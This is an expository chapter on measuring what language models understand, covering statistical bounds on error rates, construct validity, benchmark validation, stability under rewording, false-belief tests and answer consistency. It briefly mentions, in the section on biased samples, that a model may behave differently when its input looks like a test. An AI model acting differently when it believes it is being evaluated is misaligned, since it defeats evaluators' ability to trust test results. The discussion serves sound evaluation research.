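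Someone who thinks understanding depends on how a system produces its answers will reject the definition altogether, because Block's lookup table would meet both conditions in any domain where the questions are short enough.

### How many questions are enough

Nobody can ask every question about contract law, so a tester has to draw a sample. Suppose that a model gives ridiculous answers to a fraction r of the questions in a domain, and that the tester draws n questions independently. The chance of seeing no ridiculous answer is

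(1 − r)ⁿ

If r is large, a clean run is unlikely. A tester who gets one can therefore reject, with 95% confidence, every value of r that would make it less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. With no ridiculous answers in 100 questions, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions, again with no ridiculous answers. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a test of 3,000 questions would produce no ridiculous answers at most about 5% of the time.

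To meet the limit of 0.05%, a model must answer about 5,800 questions without giving a ridiculous answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate that three ridiculous answers in 10,000 would raise the bound from 0.03% to 0.09%, so the model would no longer pass. Testing a model's average score takes fewer questions. A model that averages 0.9 over 1,000 questions passes if the required grade is 0.87 and fails if it is 0.93, but the test is inconclusive if the required grade is 0.9.

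These bounds hold only for questions drawn in the same way as those in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100, which puts its failure rate below about 3%, but only when Jo's instruction stands alone in the prompt. Those trials did not include long prompts, on which the model mostly failed.

The same thing could happen in law. Suppose a model gives no ridiculous answers to 3,000 exam questions, each of which includes every relevant fact. In practice, perhaps 10% of clients leave out a fact that the answer depends on. If the model gives ridiculous answers to 5% of those clients, its overall rate is at least 0.5%, five times the exam's bound of 0.1%. Adding more such questions to the exam would not reveal this.

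The draws also have to be independent. A tester who writes 30 versions of each of 100 questions has 3,000 prompts, but a model that can answer one version can often answer the others. In the extreme case, the prompts provide no more information than the original 100 questions, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.1%.

Questions that were in a model's training data are a biased sample too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes evidence that GPT-4 did much worse on programming-contest problems that were not in its training data. A model may also act differently in ordinary use than when its input looks like a test.

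Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest using explanations to reduce the number of questions a tester must ask. If a model supplies a program for multiplying numbers, the tester can check the program and give the model credit for every multiplication question. In their example, a domain is half multiplication and half literature. Once a checked program covers the multiplication half, each literature question is worth about four ordinary questions for estimating the average score, and about two for bounding how often the model gives ridiculous answers.

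This works only if the model always uses the procedure it supplies. A plausible explanation in prose, like the reasons models gave for walking to the car wash, is not enough.

Large tests are also expensive when people have to judge the answers. At $10 per answer, which was within the usual range in 2024, a test of 10,000 questions costs $100,000. The tester has to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

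### Construct validity

Psychologists have an alternative to operationalism that allows a test to be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for a field that studies things like anxiety, which researchers cannot observe directly with a questionnaire. A construct is a capacity or trait that researchers infer from test results, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Several tests can then measure the same construct, some better than others.

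Part of the evidence comes from comparing scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, which is called convergent validity. The two sets of scores should also agree with each other more closely than with scores on a history quiz, which is called discriminant validity. If all the scores agree equally well, they are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

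A test can also leave out part of a construct or measure something outside it. A multiple-choice exam in contract law does not test drafting. An exam that requires answers in a strict computer format partly measures the ability to follow that format.

A test shown to be valid for people may not be valid for language models. Millière and Buckner point out that inferences from such a test rely on assumptions about how people solve it. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories about false beliefs, but minor changes to the stories made models do much worse. Millière and Buckner connect this to the distinction between competence, which is what a system can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A model may do well by relying on memorised patterns, or badly because of an incidental limit, such as receiving "strawberry" as tokens rather than individual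 letters.

Theorists disagree about what makes a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts and examines which one suits language models.

Denny Borsboom defends a causal account, in which a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this condition because heat makes mercury expand. A reasoning test would meet it only if something in the model that deserves the name "reasoning" produced the scores. Freiesleben thinks this condition is too demanding at present, because research on models' internals has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge.

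On the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. A law firm might let a model check leases because it passed a bar exam. The firm would have to justify each step in the inference from the exam result to the model's ability to check leases, and Messick would also have it justify the consequences of using the score. The firm wouldn't have to show that anything called legal reasoning exists inside the model. Freiesleben objects that this account makes validity very broad and gives little help in working out what a construct like reasoning is.

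In Cronbach and Meehl's own account, which is called nomological, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of lawlike relations to other constructs and to test results. Freiesleben favours this account because it explains what "reasoning" means without requiring proof that reasoning exists as a distinct thing inside the model.

To apply it, a researcher would start with a theory. Freiesleben's example is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning is a broad ability made up of narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. In this example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores but be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores.

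The researcher then builds a benchmark for each task and checks that its questions represent the task, that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task, and that it predicts whatever practical success people want it to predict. A weighted average of the task scores gives a score for reasoning. Finally, the researcher tests many models and compares the results with the theory. If the scores for reasoning and working memory don't rise together, either the benchmarks or the theory could be at fault, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

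Borsboom objects that such networks rarely identify a psychological term unambiguously. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to give the same people tests of many different constructs, whereas researchers can easily give a language model more benchmarks. This helps, but correlations across models can also result from the choice of training data. If developers who train their models on more mathematics also train them on more law, scores in the two subjects will rise together even if the models use no common ability for both.

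The objection to operationalism also applies here, in a milder form. Freiesleben accepts that researchers who use different networks have different conceptions of reasoning, so changing the network to suit language models changes what "reasoning" means. But adding one test to a large network changes the meaning only slightly, whereas for Bridgman it creates a new concept.

The human network probably does not fit language models. Kearns reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to sort the benchmark results of 591 models by the abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and could not get an acceptable fit. Kearns concludes that researchers should not apply such theories wholesale to language models. Freiesleben proposes the theory only as a starting point and expects it may need revision, so the failed fit counts against the example more than against the method.

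Psychologists have not set a reliable example either. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* says that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to measure construct validity with such networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### How designers validate benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the designers of language-model benchmarks deal with these problems. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, to 2,189, and a language model's screening left 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark and recorded how each benchmark worked.

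| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The designers define what they want to measure | 78.2% |
| They give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| They choose at least some questions at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| They use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| They use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Concepts whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness", accounted for 47.8% of the definitions. More than four in five benchmarks include no randomly chosen questions, so the 3/n bound calculated above doesn't apply to them, however many questions a model answers without a ridiculous mistake.

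The way designers choose questions can subtly distort results. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that people sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well the model will do with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems. Its designers wanted to measure reasoning, but the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models did noticeably worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the original ones were in their training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but find it less clear what a score implies about logical reasoning. They recommend that designers test such component skills separately, include reworded questions, keep some questions secret,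 and study the errors. If most errors come from misreading the problem, for example, the benchmark partly measures reading comprehension.

The percentages are approximate. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, they agreed moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference, and everything after 2024. Even the 53.4% is a high estimate, because it includes papers whose designers only suggested that their questions reflect what users want.

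### Separating ability from size

Researchers can also look for constructs in the scores. Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of task, including counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, which makes discriminant validity hard to establish. If scores in law and geography both rise with size, they will correlate even if the two subjects require different abilities.

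The usual method, factor analysis, explains a model's many scores by a few hidden abilities:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of scores, f is the list of abilities, L contains the weight of each ability in each task, and e is measurement error. Kearns's structured capabilities model adds that abilities depend partly on the number of weights in the language model, n:

f = w log n + ε

The numbers in w measure how strongly each ability grows with size, and ε represents the differences that size doesn't explain. Kearns also transforms the scores to account for guessing and for leveling off near 100%.

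Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which was related to size and accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. The structured model produced three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. But a version with the transformed scores and no information about size produced almost the same three factors, so the transformation probably explains most of the difference between the two results.

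Kearns then used the estimated abilities to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. The structured model had a lower error than a rival method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). The analysis was also exploratory. Kearns interpreted the factors after seeing which tasks they covered, and did not show that the factors cause the scores. The approach is promising, but these results are weak evidence that the three factors are real abilities.

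### Writing an operational description

Reporting what a language model can do doesn't require settling which constructs are real. An operational description needs six parts. For the claim "The model understands contract law", they might be as follows.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System | One version of a model, with fixed instructions and no search tool |
| Task | Read a contract and a statement of facts, then say whether the seller has broken the contract and which clause decides it |
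| Range of cases | Contracts for the sale of goods, drawn at random from those one law firm handled after the model's training ended |
| Changes applied | New names and wording, which should not affect the answer; a later delivery date, which should |
| Measure | The average score from two contract lawyers, and the share of contracts with a ridiculous answer to any version |
| Threshold | An average of at least 0.8, and 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of contracts get a ridiculous answer |

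The claim then becomes: "With these instructions and no search tool, this version of the model can tell whether a seller has broken a contract of the kind this firm handles. On 3,000 randomly drawn contracts, each in three versions, it averaged at least 0.8 and gave no ridiculous answers." The lawyers have to agree in advance on what counts as ridiculous, such as relying on a clause that isn't there. We count the 3,000 contracts rather than the 9,000 prompts because the three versions of a contract are not independent of each other.

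Each part of the description prevents a misunderstanding. If the description omits the system, a reader might expect the same results from the model inside a company's product, where a longer prompt could change them. If it omits the range of cases, a reader might assume the claim covers employment contracts. The changes show whether the model's answers depend on the relevant facts and only those.

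The threshold should depend on how the model will be used. If two lawyers judge three versions of each of 3,000 contracts, the test requires 18,000 judgments and would cost $900,000 at $50 each. A test of 300 contracts would cost $90,000, but the bound would rise to 1%. That may be good enough for a firm whose lawyers check every answer, but not for a service that advises the public directly.

The description applies only to the conditions it states. If the firm also wants to use the model for leases, it needs a new test or evidence that both kinds of work depend on the same ability.

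## Stability when only the wording changes

The contract-law test made two kinds of change to each contract. New names and wording should leave the answer as it was, while a later delivery date should alter it. Write f(q) for a model's answer to a question q and r(q) for the right answer. The model is stable over a set of changes if, for every change t in the set,

f(t(q)) = f(q), where r(t(q)) = r(q)

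It is sensitive to a change s that alters the right answer if it gives the new one:

f(s(q)) = r(s(q)), where r(s(q)) ≠ r(q)

A tester needs to check both that a model's answer stays the same when only the wording changes and that it changes when the relevant facts do. A model that ignores its input and always replies "The seller has broken the contract" would pass the first test, but it would give the same reply even when a later delivery date changes the correct answer. Neither test measures whether a model's answers to different questions agree with each other.

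Stability doesn't imply success either. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, calls behaviour robust if minor changes in conditions don't affect it, and points out that people can fail robustly. Someone who always holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. The models that recommended walking to the car wash under all six phrasings failed robustly in this sense. Yetman's definition also covers conditions that a system could encounter but never does, so any list of rewordings is only a sample of the ones that matter.

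### What an average hides

Suppose that a tester puts 100 questions to two models, each question in ten wordings, and both models average 90%. Model A is right on 90 of the questions however the tester words them, and wrong on the other ten every time. Model B has a 90% chance of being right on each wording of each question, independently of the others. The chance that B gets all ten wordings of a question right is

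0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So A answers 90 questions correctly in every wording, and B only about 35.

A user of model A benefits from knowing which topics to avoid, since rewording a question will not help. Model B can be wrong on any topic, but a user who asks in three different wordings and takes the majority answer will be right about 97% of the time.

Most real models fall between A and B. If pᵢ is the chance that a model gets a random wording of question i right, the usual score is the average of pᵢ, while the share of questions it gets right in all ten wordings is the average of pᵢ¹⁰. Kelly and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested models on easy prompts and required success on every try and every variant.

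### Prompt formats and scoring

Psychologists who study language have long used minimal pairs, sentences that differ in a single respect. In 2020 two groups of researchers adapted the idea for testing language software. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues released CheckList, a method for building test suites that include invariance tests, in which a change to the input should not change the answer. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, for which experts make small edits to existing test questions, usually changing the right answer.

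Later studies changed only the format of the prompt and found large effects. In one case, labelling multiple-choice options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of the effect came from the scoring. One common method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options and counts the most likely one as its answer, without looking at a written reply. Another searches the written reply for a fixed form of words. Either method can mark a model wrong when a new prompt only changes how it expresses the right answer.

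Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompts for each. They scored the replies in the usual way where they could, and also had another language model judge whether each reply matched the right answer. Under the usual scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the judge's scoring, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The two methods gave similar results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose scoring program recognises equivalent expressions, so the fault lay with crude scoring rather than automatic scoring in general.

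Hua and colleagues conclude that models are much more stable than earlier studies suggested. But a steady average can hide changes on individual questions, as model B's would. For a more direct measure of stability, Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same grade under all 12 prompts |
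|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science) | Gemma-2 | 52% |

If Gemma-2 had been like model B on ARC-Challenge, only about 28% of the questions would have had the same grade all 12 times. The actual figure was 86%, which is much closer to model A. On GPQA Diamond, however, the grade depended on the prompt for nearly half the questions. This is unsurprising if Gemma-2 was often guessing, since a slight change in the prompt can change a guess. Random choice of tokens cannot explain the differences, because the models always picked the most likely token. Hua and colleagues take all these figures as evidence that prompts hardly matter, which fits the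 results on SimpleQA and ARC-Challenge much better than those on MATH or GPQA Diamond.

### New names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind uses GSM8K, the set of school word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems. New numbers change the right answer but not the steps that lead to it, so a model that can solve one version should be able to solve the others.

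The scores of all 25 models varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points. Most models also scored higher on the original problems than on the new ones, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, by Desi Ivanova and two co-authors, replies that the variation is to be expected of any solver that sometimes slips in its arithmetic, as people do. If a model has the same chance p of solving each of N problems, the standard deviation of the number it solves is

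√(Np(1 − p))

For Gemma2-9B, which averaged 79.1%, this is about 4.1 problems in 100. The actual figure was 3.0, so its scores varied less than the assumption predicts.

The actual figure can still serve as a measure of instability. A model like A, whose result on each template never changes, would get the same score on all 50 sets. For other models, the variance of the score, σ², is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the templates, if the results are independent. Two versions of problem i get different grades with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average chance of a different grade is

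2σ²/N

This comes to about 18% for Gemma2-9B and about 7% for GPT-4o, whose standard deviation was 1.9. Gemma2-9B was therefore noticeably unstable, even though the spread that drew attention was no larger than one should expect.

The lower scores on the new problems may be due to larger numbers rather than memorised originals. In one original problem a child has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts article estimates that these larger numbers would reduce by 4.5 points the chance that Phi-3.5-mini gets all the arithmetic right. The model's score on the whole benchmark fell by 5.9 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their statistical test, but accept that the falls are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

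Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and accounted for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, compared with about one expected by chance. The new problems contained larger numbers overall, and when Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

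Długosz and colleagues also tried other prompts to find out what was going wrong. The effect disappeared for phi-2 when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer, which suggests that it had trouble with the arithmetic rather than with choosing the steps. For gemma-2b, the effect disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities under a heading. Two other models showed the effect only with the original prompt and handled large numbers fairly well, so the researchers suspect that these two relied on learned patterns. All the models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and the diagnoses are tentative, but the diagnoses are a good reason not to treat a lower score as a sign of one particular weakness.

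### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

When the problems contained such clauses, GPT-4o's average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Showing some models eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause made almost no difference. These drops are much larger than those from changing names and numbers, and arithmetic is unlikely to be the cause.

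The clauses may not all have been irrelevant. Someone who hears that five kiwis were small may reasonably wonder why the speaker mentioned it. Another problem asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. The models left out the donated items, which is an understandable reading. In a third problem, a shopper has to pay today's prices, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview mistakenly took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

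*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tries to separate the two kinds of error. Because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with added clauses, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. GPT-5.5 judged the added clause truly irrelevant in only 117 of them. On the unfiltered problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as badly as the original results suggest. On the 117, they lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss. Since the test used the 2024 version of GPT-4o, the improvement came from the choice of problems rather than progress in the models.

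The filter may have removed too much. If GPT-5.5 tends to treat stray remarks as relevant, as the tested models seem to, it will reject the clauses that mislead them. One rejected clause was "though last month they were on sale for €12 each". Most people would probably ignore this when working out a bill at today's prices, and it closely resembles the remark about last year's prices that misled o1-preview. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the filtering instead, it kept 36% of the clauses rather than 12%, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. But Opus is itself one of the language models under test, so asking people which clauses they would ignore would be a better check. With only 117 problems, a real loss of a few points could also go unnoticed.

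Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, instead paired each distracting clause with a harmless one that contained the same number in a neutral description. The two versions of the problem were equally long. Llama-3.3-70B's scores were as follows.

| Version of the problems | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No added clause | 95.0% |
| Neutral clause without a number | 94.1% |
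| Neutral clause with a number | 89.8% |
| Distracting clause with the same number | 78.0% |

The extra length lowered the model's score by about 1 point, the presence of a number by another 4, and the content of the clause by another 12. Qu and Gomes checked a sample of the problems to confirm that the clauses did not change the right answer, but they did not test how people would read them. Some of the 12 points may therefore reflect reasonable misreadings. Qu and Gomes also traced the failures to one stage of the model's internal processing.

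Other tests from 2026 had mixed results. *DAGGER* (2026) found that distracting clauses lowered the scores of models trained to reason at length by between 14 and 20 points, and the score of one ordinary model by 41. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 kinds of distortion to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as the far smaller Nemotron-7B. Yet Opus had shown no clear loss on the filtered clauses. The models did relatively well on substitutions of meaning. The open models did worst on problems with distorted syntax or a visual encoding, which goes well beyond rewording. A claim that a model is stable therefore has to specify which changes the testers made.

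### When the story changes and the answer should too

A different difficulty affects false-belief tasks, such as the Sally-Anne task, which test whether models can keep track of what people believe. In one version, by Michal Kosinski, a container holds ice cream but its label says "jam". Anna, who has never seen it before, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say what she loves eating, and the correct answer is jam because she cannot see inside. GPT-4 solved 90% of Kosinski's tasks of this kind.

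In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed the story to make the container transparent. Anna can now see the ice cream, so the answer should change, but GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability to the word on the label. This is a failure of sensitivity, or too much stability, because the model kept the familiar answer when the facts no longer supported it.

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) gives a similar example. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. Natalie will look in box A if she was out of the room during the move, and in box B if she was there all along. ChatGPT answered the first version correctly and the second wrongly, although the second involves no false belief.

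In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and Jones (2024) looked for the point where the reasoning about the transparent container fails. They spelled out one inference at a time in 14 stories and asked GPT-4 about each version 20 times.

| Change to the transparent-container story | GPT-4's correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" instead of "transparent" | 20% |
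| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Guessing between the two foods would give 50%, so the original story misled GPT-4. The sentences about recognising the label and recognising the contents are almost identical, but GPT-4's scores with them differ by 63 points, so the extra length alone does not explain the improvement. GPT-3.5 improved much less, reaching only 54% when Anna recognised the contents.

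Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching surface patterns but that its grasp of other minds was less robust than a person's. Keller and Eisenmann argue that many of the errors arose because a model trained on text has never seen a transparent bag. The results don't fit this explanation well, because adding that anyone could see inside the bag made no difference. GPT-4 seems instead to have failed to account for the fact that people usually recognise what they look at.

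That inference is arguably part of understanding other minds, as Pi and colleagues accept, so the sentence that helped GPT-4 succeed gave it some of what the test was meant to measure. Jo's most successful instruction for the car-wash question was fairer help, because it told the model to set out the situation without adding facts about the car.

Pi and colleagues cite a study by James Strachan and others in which human participants were also relatively unsuccessful at the transparent version. Such comparisons with people are rare. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that nobody would expect such variable results from a schoolchild who really understood the mathematics, but they reported no results from schoolchildren.

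### From a failure to a missing capacity

Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor starts to wonder whether the student cheated or memorised the answers. People who deny that language models have some mental capacity often reason in the same way, in what Grzankowski and colleagues call the robustness strategy:

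1. If a model has a capacity, it should succeed reliably at every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of this type.
3. Therefore people should be less confident that the model has the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains the model's successes.

How much less confident they should be depends on how often a system that does have the capacity would fail:

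odds of the capacity afterwards = odds before × P(failure | has it) / P(failure | lacks it)

Suppose systems without the capacity fail a certain question 80% of the time. If systems with it fail 40% of the time, a failure halves the odds that a system has the capacity. If they fail only 1% of the time, a failure divides those odds by 80. The most obvious way to estimate the failure rate of systems with the capacity is from the results of people who clearly have it, which is why the poor human scores on the transparent container matter.

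One reply to the first premise is that performance can fall short of competence, a distinction that goes back to Noam Chomsky. People who know arithmetic still make mistakes when they are distracted. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that a language model may likewise fail at something it is competent to do because the task makes extra demands, the model has too little computation available, or one internal mechanism interferes with another. A familiar obstacle is that models receive words such as "strawberry" as tokens, which hide the individual letters.

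People could use this reply to excuse any failure, so researchers can test it by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the failure disappears. If tokenisation is the cause, a model should do better when someone types the word with spaces between the letters. Letting phi-2 write a program was such a test, and it supported the view that arithmetic was the obstacle. Telling GPT-4 that Anna recognised the ice cream was a weaker test, because it gave away part of the answer.

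The second premise can also be false if the task requires something besides the capacity in question. The kiwi problem tests arithmetic, but also whether the solver can guess why someone would mention small kiwis.

Grzankowski and colleagues add that people make comparable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah. Nobody concludes that they don't know the story. Early or small language models often made the same mistake. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of his injured son, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave the same answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash. People may be less prone to this error, but it resembles the Moses one because in both cases a familiar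 question triggers a familiar answer.

The comparison is most convincing for isolated trick questions, and less so when a model gets four out of five altered stories wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a bad enough pattern of errors could be strong evidence that a model lacks a capacity.

Someone who uses the robustness strategy also has to show that memory explains the successes better than the capacity does. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so testers usually write new questions. But if a tester only changes the names in a published false-belief story, a model could still rely on its memory of the original. Grzankowski and colleagues say nobody has settled how different a new question must be. Human performance also depends on practice and on how a question is phrased, so a standard that forbids any help from familiar examples would be too strict for people too.

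Deciding how closely the capacity must resemble the human one is also difficult. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. A theory that requires this discomfort for belief will exclude a system that lacks it, while a very loose theory will attribute beliefs to chess computers. The required resemblance also affects which failures count as evidence against understanding. If understanding a word problem includes guessing what the speaker meant to convey, the kiwi answers are evidence against it, but if it means only choosing the right operations for a given reading, they may not be.

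Millière and Rathkopf warn against two forms of what they call anthropocentric bias. One is to assume that a model's failure at a task always shows a lack of competence. The other is to treat any difference between a model's method and a person's as proof that the model's method isn't general, even when the model does as well as people or better. A model that writes a program for every word problem works differently from a child, but its method may cover more cases than the child's.

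A law firm that wants to use a model now has to plan around the model's performance, whatever its competence. If the model misses the delivery date in one wording out of ten, some clients will get bad advice even if the model is able to find it. But knowing the cause can help the firm choose a remedy. It could remove irrelevant details from the client's account, or ask the question in several wordings and have a lawyer review any case where the answers differ. Neither precaution will catch an error the model makes in every wording.

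## Consistency between related answers

A lawyer can also check a model by asking related questions and seeing whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a contract requires delivery by 1 March and allows no exceptions. If one answer is that the goods arrived late and another is that the seller complied with the delivery clause, the lawyer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing when the goods arrived.

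Consistency is a property of a set of answers to different questions. The set is consistent if all the answers can be true together. Stability, by contrast, concerns a single question in several wordings. To measure consistency, a tester can choose a set P of pairs of related questions and calculate the share of pairs whose answers are compatible:

C = (1/|P|) Σ c(i, j), summed over the pairs (i, j) in P

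Here c(i, j) is 1 if the answers to questions i and j can both be true, and 0 otherwise. The table applies this to three models and three questions about goods that arrived on 5 March. Whether two answers are compatible depends on the clause but not on when the goods actually arrived.

| Model | Was the delivery late? | Was it on time? | Did the seller break the clause? | Correct answers | Consistent pairs |
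|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| B | No | Yes | No | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| C | Yes | No | No | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Model B is perfectly consistent and always wrong. Model C is mostly right, but its last answer contradicts the other two.

Two incompatible answers include at least one error, so inconsistency still sets a minimum for the model's error rate. If no question appears in more than one pair, that minimum is (1 − C)/2. A model that contradicts itself on 20% of such pairs is therefore wrong on at least 10% of the questions. Calculating the minimum doesn't require an answer key, so the method also works for questions that nobody can yet answer. However, a model with a perfect consistency score can have any error rate.

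Checking answers in pairs can also miss a contradiction. A model's answers might put high tide at harbour A before harbour B, at B before C, and at C before A, all on the same tide. Any two of these answers can be true together, but all three cannot.

### Contradictions and missing inferences

The simplest tests check logical consistency. Some use negation, as in the questions about whether the delivery was late or on time. Others use implication. *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from earlier work: a model that answers "no" to "Is the rose red?" should not answer "red" to "What color is the rose?"

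A third kind of test reverses a statement. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. For example, a model trained on the sentence "The harbourmaster of Dunmouth is Ann Reed" might be able to name the harbourmaster but not say who Ann Reed is. The tester has to choose statements that remain true when reversed, unlike "A penguin is a bird".

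If the model replies that it doesn't know who Ann Reed is, it has failed to draw an inference but has not contradicted itself. This failure matters on accounts such as Kvanvig's that tie understanding to connections between pieces of information. A test that counts only contradictions will miss it, and will give a perfect score to a model that answers "I don't know" to everything.

### Answers and the background they rest on

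People expect someone who can answer a question about mountains to know other things about mountains too. Sahu and colleagues tried to measure whether language models meet this expectation, a property they call conceptual consistency. They used multiple-choice questions about common sense, and for each one they collected related facts from ConceptNet, a database of linked concepts. If the question is whether a mountain's peak almost always reaches above the tree line, the related facts might include that trees grow on mountains and not on tundra. The facts have to involve the same concepts as the question but don't have to prove the answer.

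The researchers turned each fact into a yes-or-no question and paired it with a false one. A model's background score for a main question is

S = ½ (share of true facts accepted + share of false facts rejected)

The false facts are needed because some small models said "yes" to almost everything. A model that always says "yes" gets a score of ½.

Conceptual consistency measures how well the background score predicts whether the model answers the main question correctly. A model that scores poorly on the background questions about mountains and answers the main question wrongly fits the prediction, even if its answers contradict one another. The metric therefore does not measure whether a model's answers can all be true together.

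Across ten models with up to 66 billion weights, the scores were fairly low but generally rose with size. Sahu and colleagues concluded that larger models are more consistent as well as more accurate. But their statistic, average precision, tends to rise with accuracy anyway. If the background scores predicted nothing, a model that got 30% of the main questions right would score about 0.3, and one that got 60% right about 0.6. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from greater accuracy alone.

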